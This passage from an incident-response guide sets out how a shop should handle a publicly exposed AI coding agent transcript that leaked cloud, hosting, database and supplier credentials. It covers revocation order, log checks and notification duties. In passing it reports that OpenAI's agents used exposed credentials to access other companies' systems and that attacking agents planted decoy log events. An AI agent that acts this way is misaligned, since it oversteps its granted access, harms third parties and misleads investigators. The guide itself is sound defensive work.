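1. **09:05: close access.** The owner blocks the port in the firewall but leaves the machine on and the folder in place. They don't close the terminal window either, because by default Python's file server prints its list of visitors there and doesn't save it.
2. **09:10: preserve evidence.** They save the terminal's text, copy the folder with its dates to restricted storage, and export the Amazon account's activity log. They also pause Claude Code's clean-up, in case the original transcript is nearly 30 days old.
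3. **09:20: list what the files name.** One person runs two secret scanners while another reads the files. They write down each credential and each system, with its owner.
4. **09:25: start revoking.** They don't wait for the list to be complete. The credential with the greatest reach goes first.
5. **10:30: check for use.** They search each system's log from Monday at 16:00 until the minute its credential stopped working.
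6. **13:00: fix the recorded weaknesses.** They take the test site offline and repair the password reset.
7. **15:00: tell the remaining owners** of systems that the files describe.

This is the order of revocation:

| Credential | What a thief could do with it | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon administrator's key | Control the whole cloud account and create new logins | 09:25 |
| Hosting key | Put malicious code on the shop's website | 09:35 |
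| Database password | Read all the orders, but only from inside the network | 10:00 |
| Supplier's login | Read and change the supplier's stock lists | By the supplier, after a phone call at 09:25 |

The owner should call the supplier straight away because only the supplier can cancel that login. The database password can wait until 10:00 because changing it too early would stop the shop from taking orders. If the log shows that somebody has used the hosting key, the owner should change the password at once and accept the interruption, because code on the website could reach the database.

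The Amazon key was public for 17 hours and 5 minutes and remained usable for another 20 minutes. The check must cover that whole period and look for any new account or key that a thief created, because these would still work after the original key was cancelled. A log that shows nothing unusual is weak reassurance, because a thief with a valid login looks like an ordinary user. For the same reason, breaches that begin with stolen credentials can take up to 186 days to identify, according to an IBM figure that GitGuardian cites.

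In this case, the terminal shows that an unknown address downloaded the transcript at 02:14. The shop must assume that somebody now knows how its systems are laid out, and should closely watch the systems named in the transcript for months.

An agent can help investigate an exposure. Hugging Face used one to reconstruct its July break-in from more than 17,000 recorded events, some of which were decoys created by the attacking agents. But an agent that reads the leaked files copies their contents into a new transcript, so it should run in a separate directory that the company protects as evidence.

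A company that stopped at 09:05 would have left four credentials working and a known flaw open. Deleting the public files would add little protection, because other services may keep copies, as they did after the Hugging Face leak. Many owners stop there or do nothing. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, over 64% still worked in January 2026. Hugging Face also began replacing credentials that were not on its list of stolen ones, a sensible precaution when nobody can be sure the list is complete.

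### Telling the owners of other systems

If the transcript contains customers' names or addresses, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires the shop to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The deadline is therefore about 09:00 on Friday. A firm that handles personal data for a client must tell the client without undue delay.

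The law is much less clear about a map. A server's address or a note about a late update usually isn't personal data, so these rules may not apply. A contract may require notice, especially if the agent was working for a client. If the agent merely came across the system of a company with which the shop has no contract, it's unclear whether the shop owes that company anything.

Recent practice suggests what companies consider reasonable. Hugging Face said it would contact affected parties "directly as required", which leaves unclear who must be told. OpenAI found that its agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised to notify the services' owners directly, and named Modal Labs as another company whose systems the agents had accessed.

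Reporting an exposure early can also help the organisation that reports it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only after making the request that both companies were investigating the same incident.

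Contractors may have the most people to notify after an exposure. Passwork's *The state of secrets sprawl in 2026* summarises GitGuardian's finding of 1,834 critical incidents at 13 consulting firms, possibly affecting 1,203 clients. These incidents weren't specifically leaks of agent files, but a consultant's agent can record details of several clients' systems in one state directory.

The shop should tell any owner who can act on the information, even where no law requires it. The message should say which system the files described, what they revealed, when they were public and which credentials the shop has cancelled. It shouldn't include the transcript, which would give the recipient everyone else's secrets. Some companies publish a contact for such reports at `/.well-known/security.txt` on their website.
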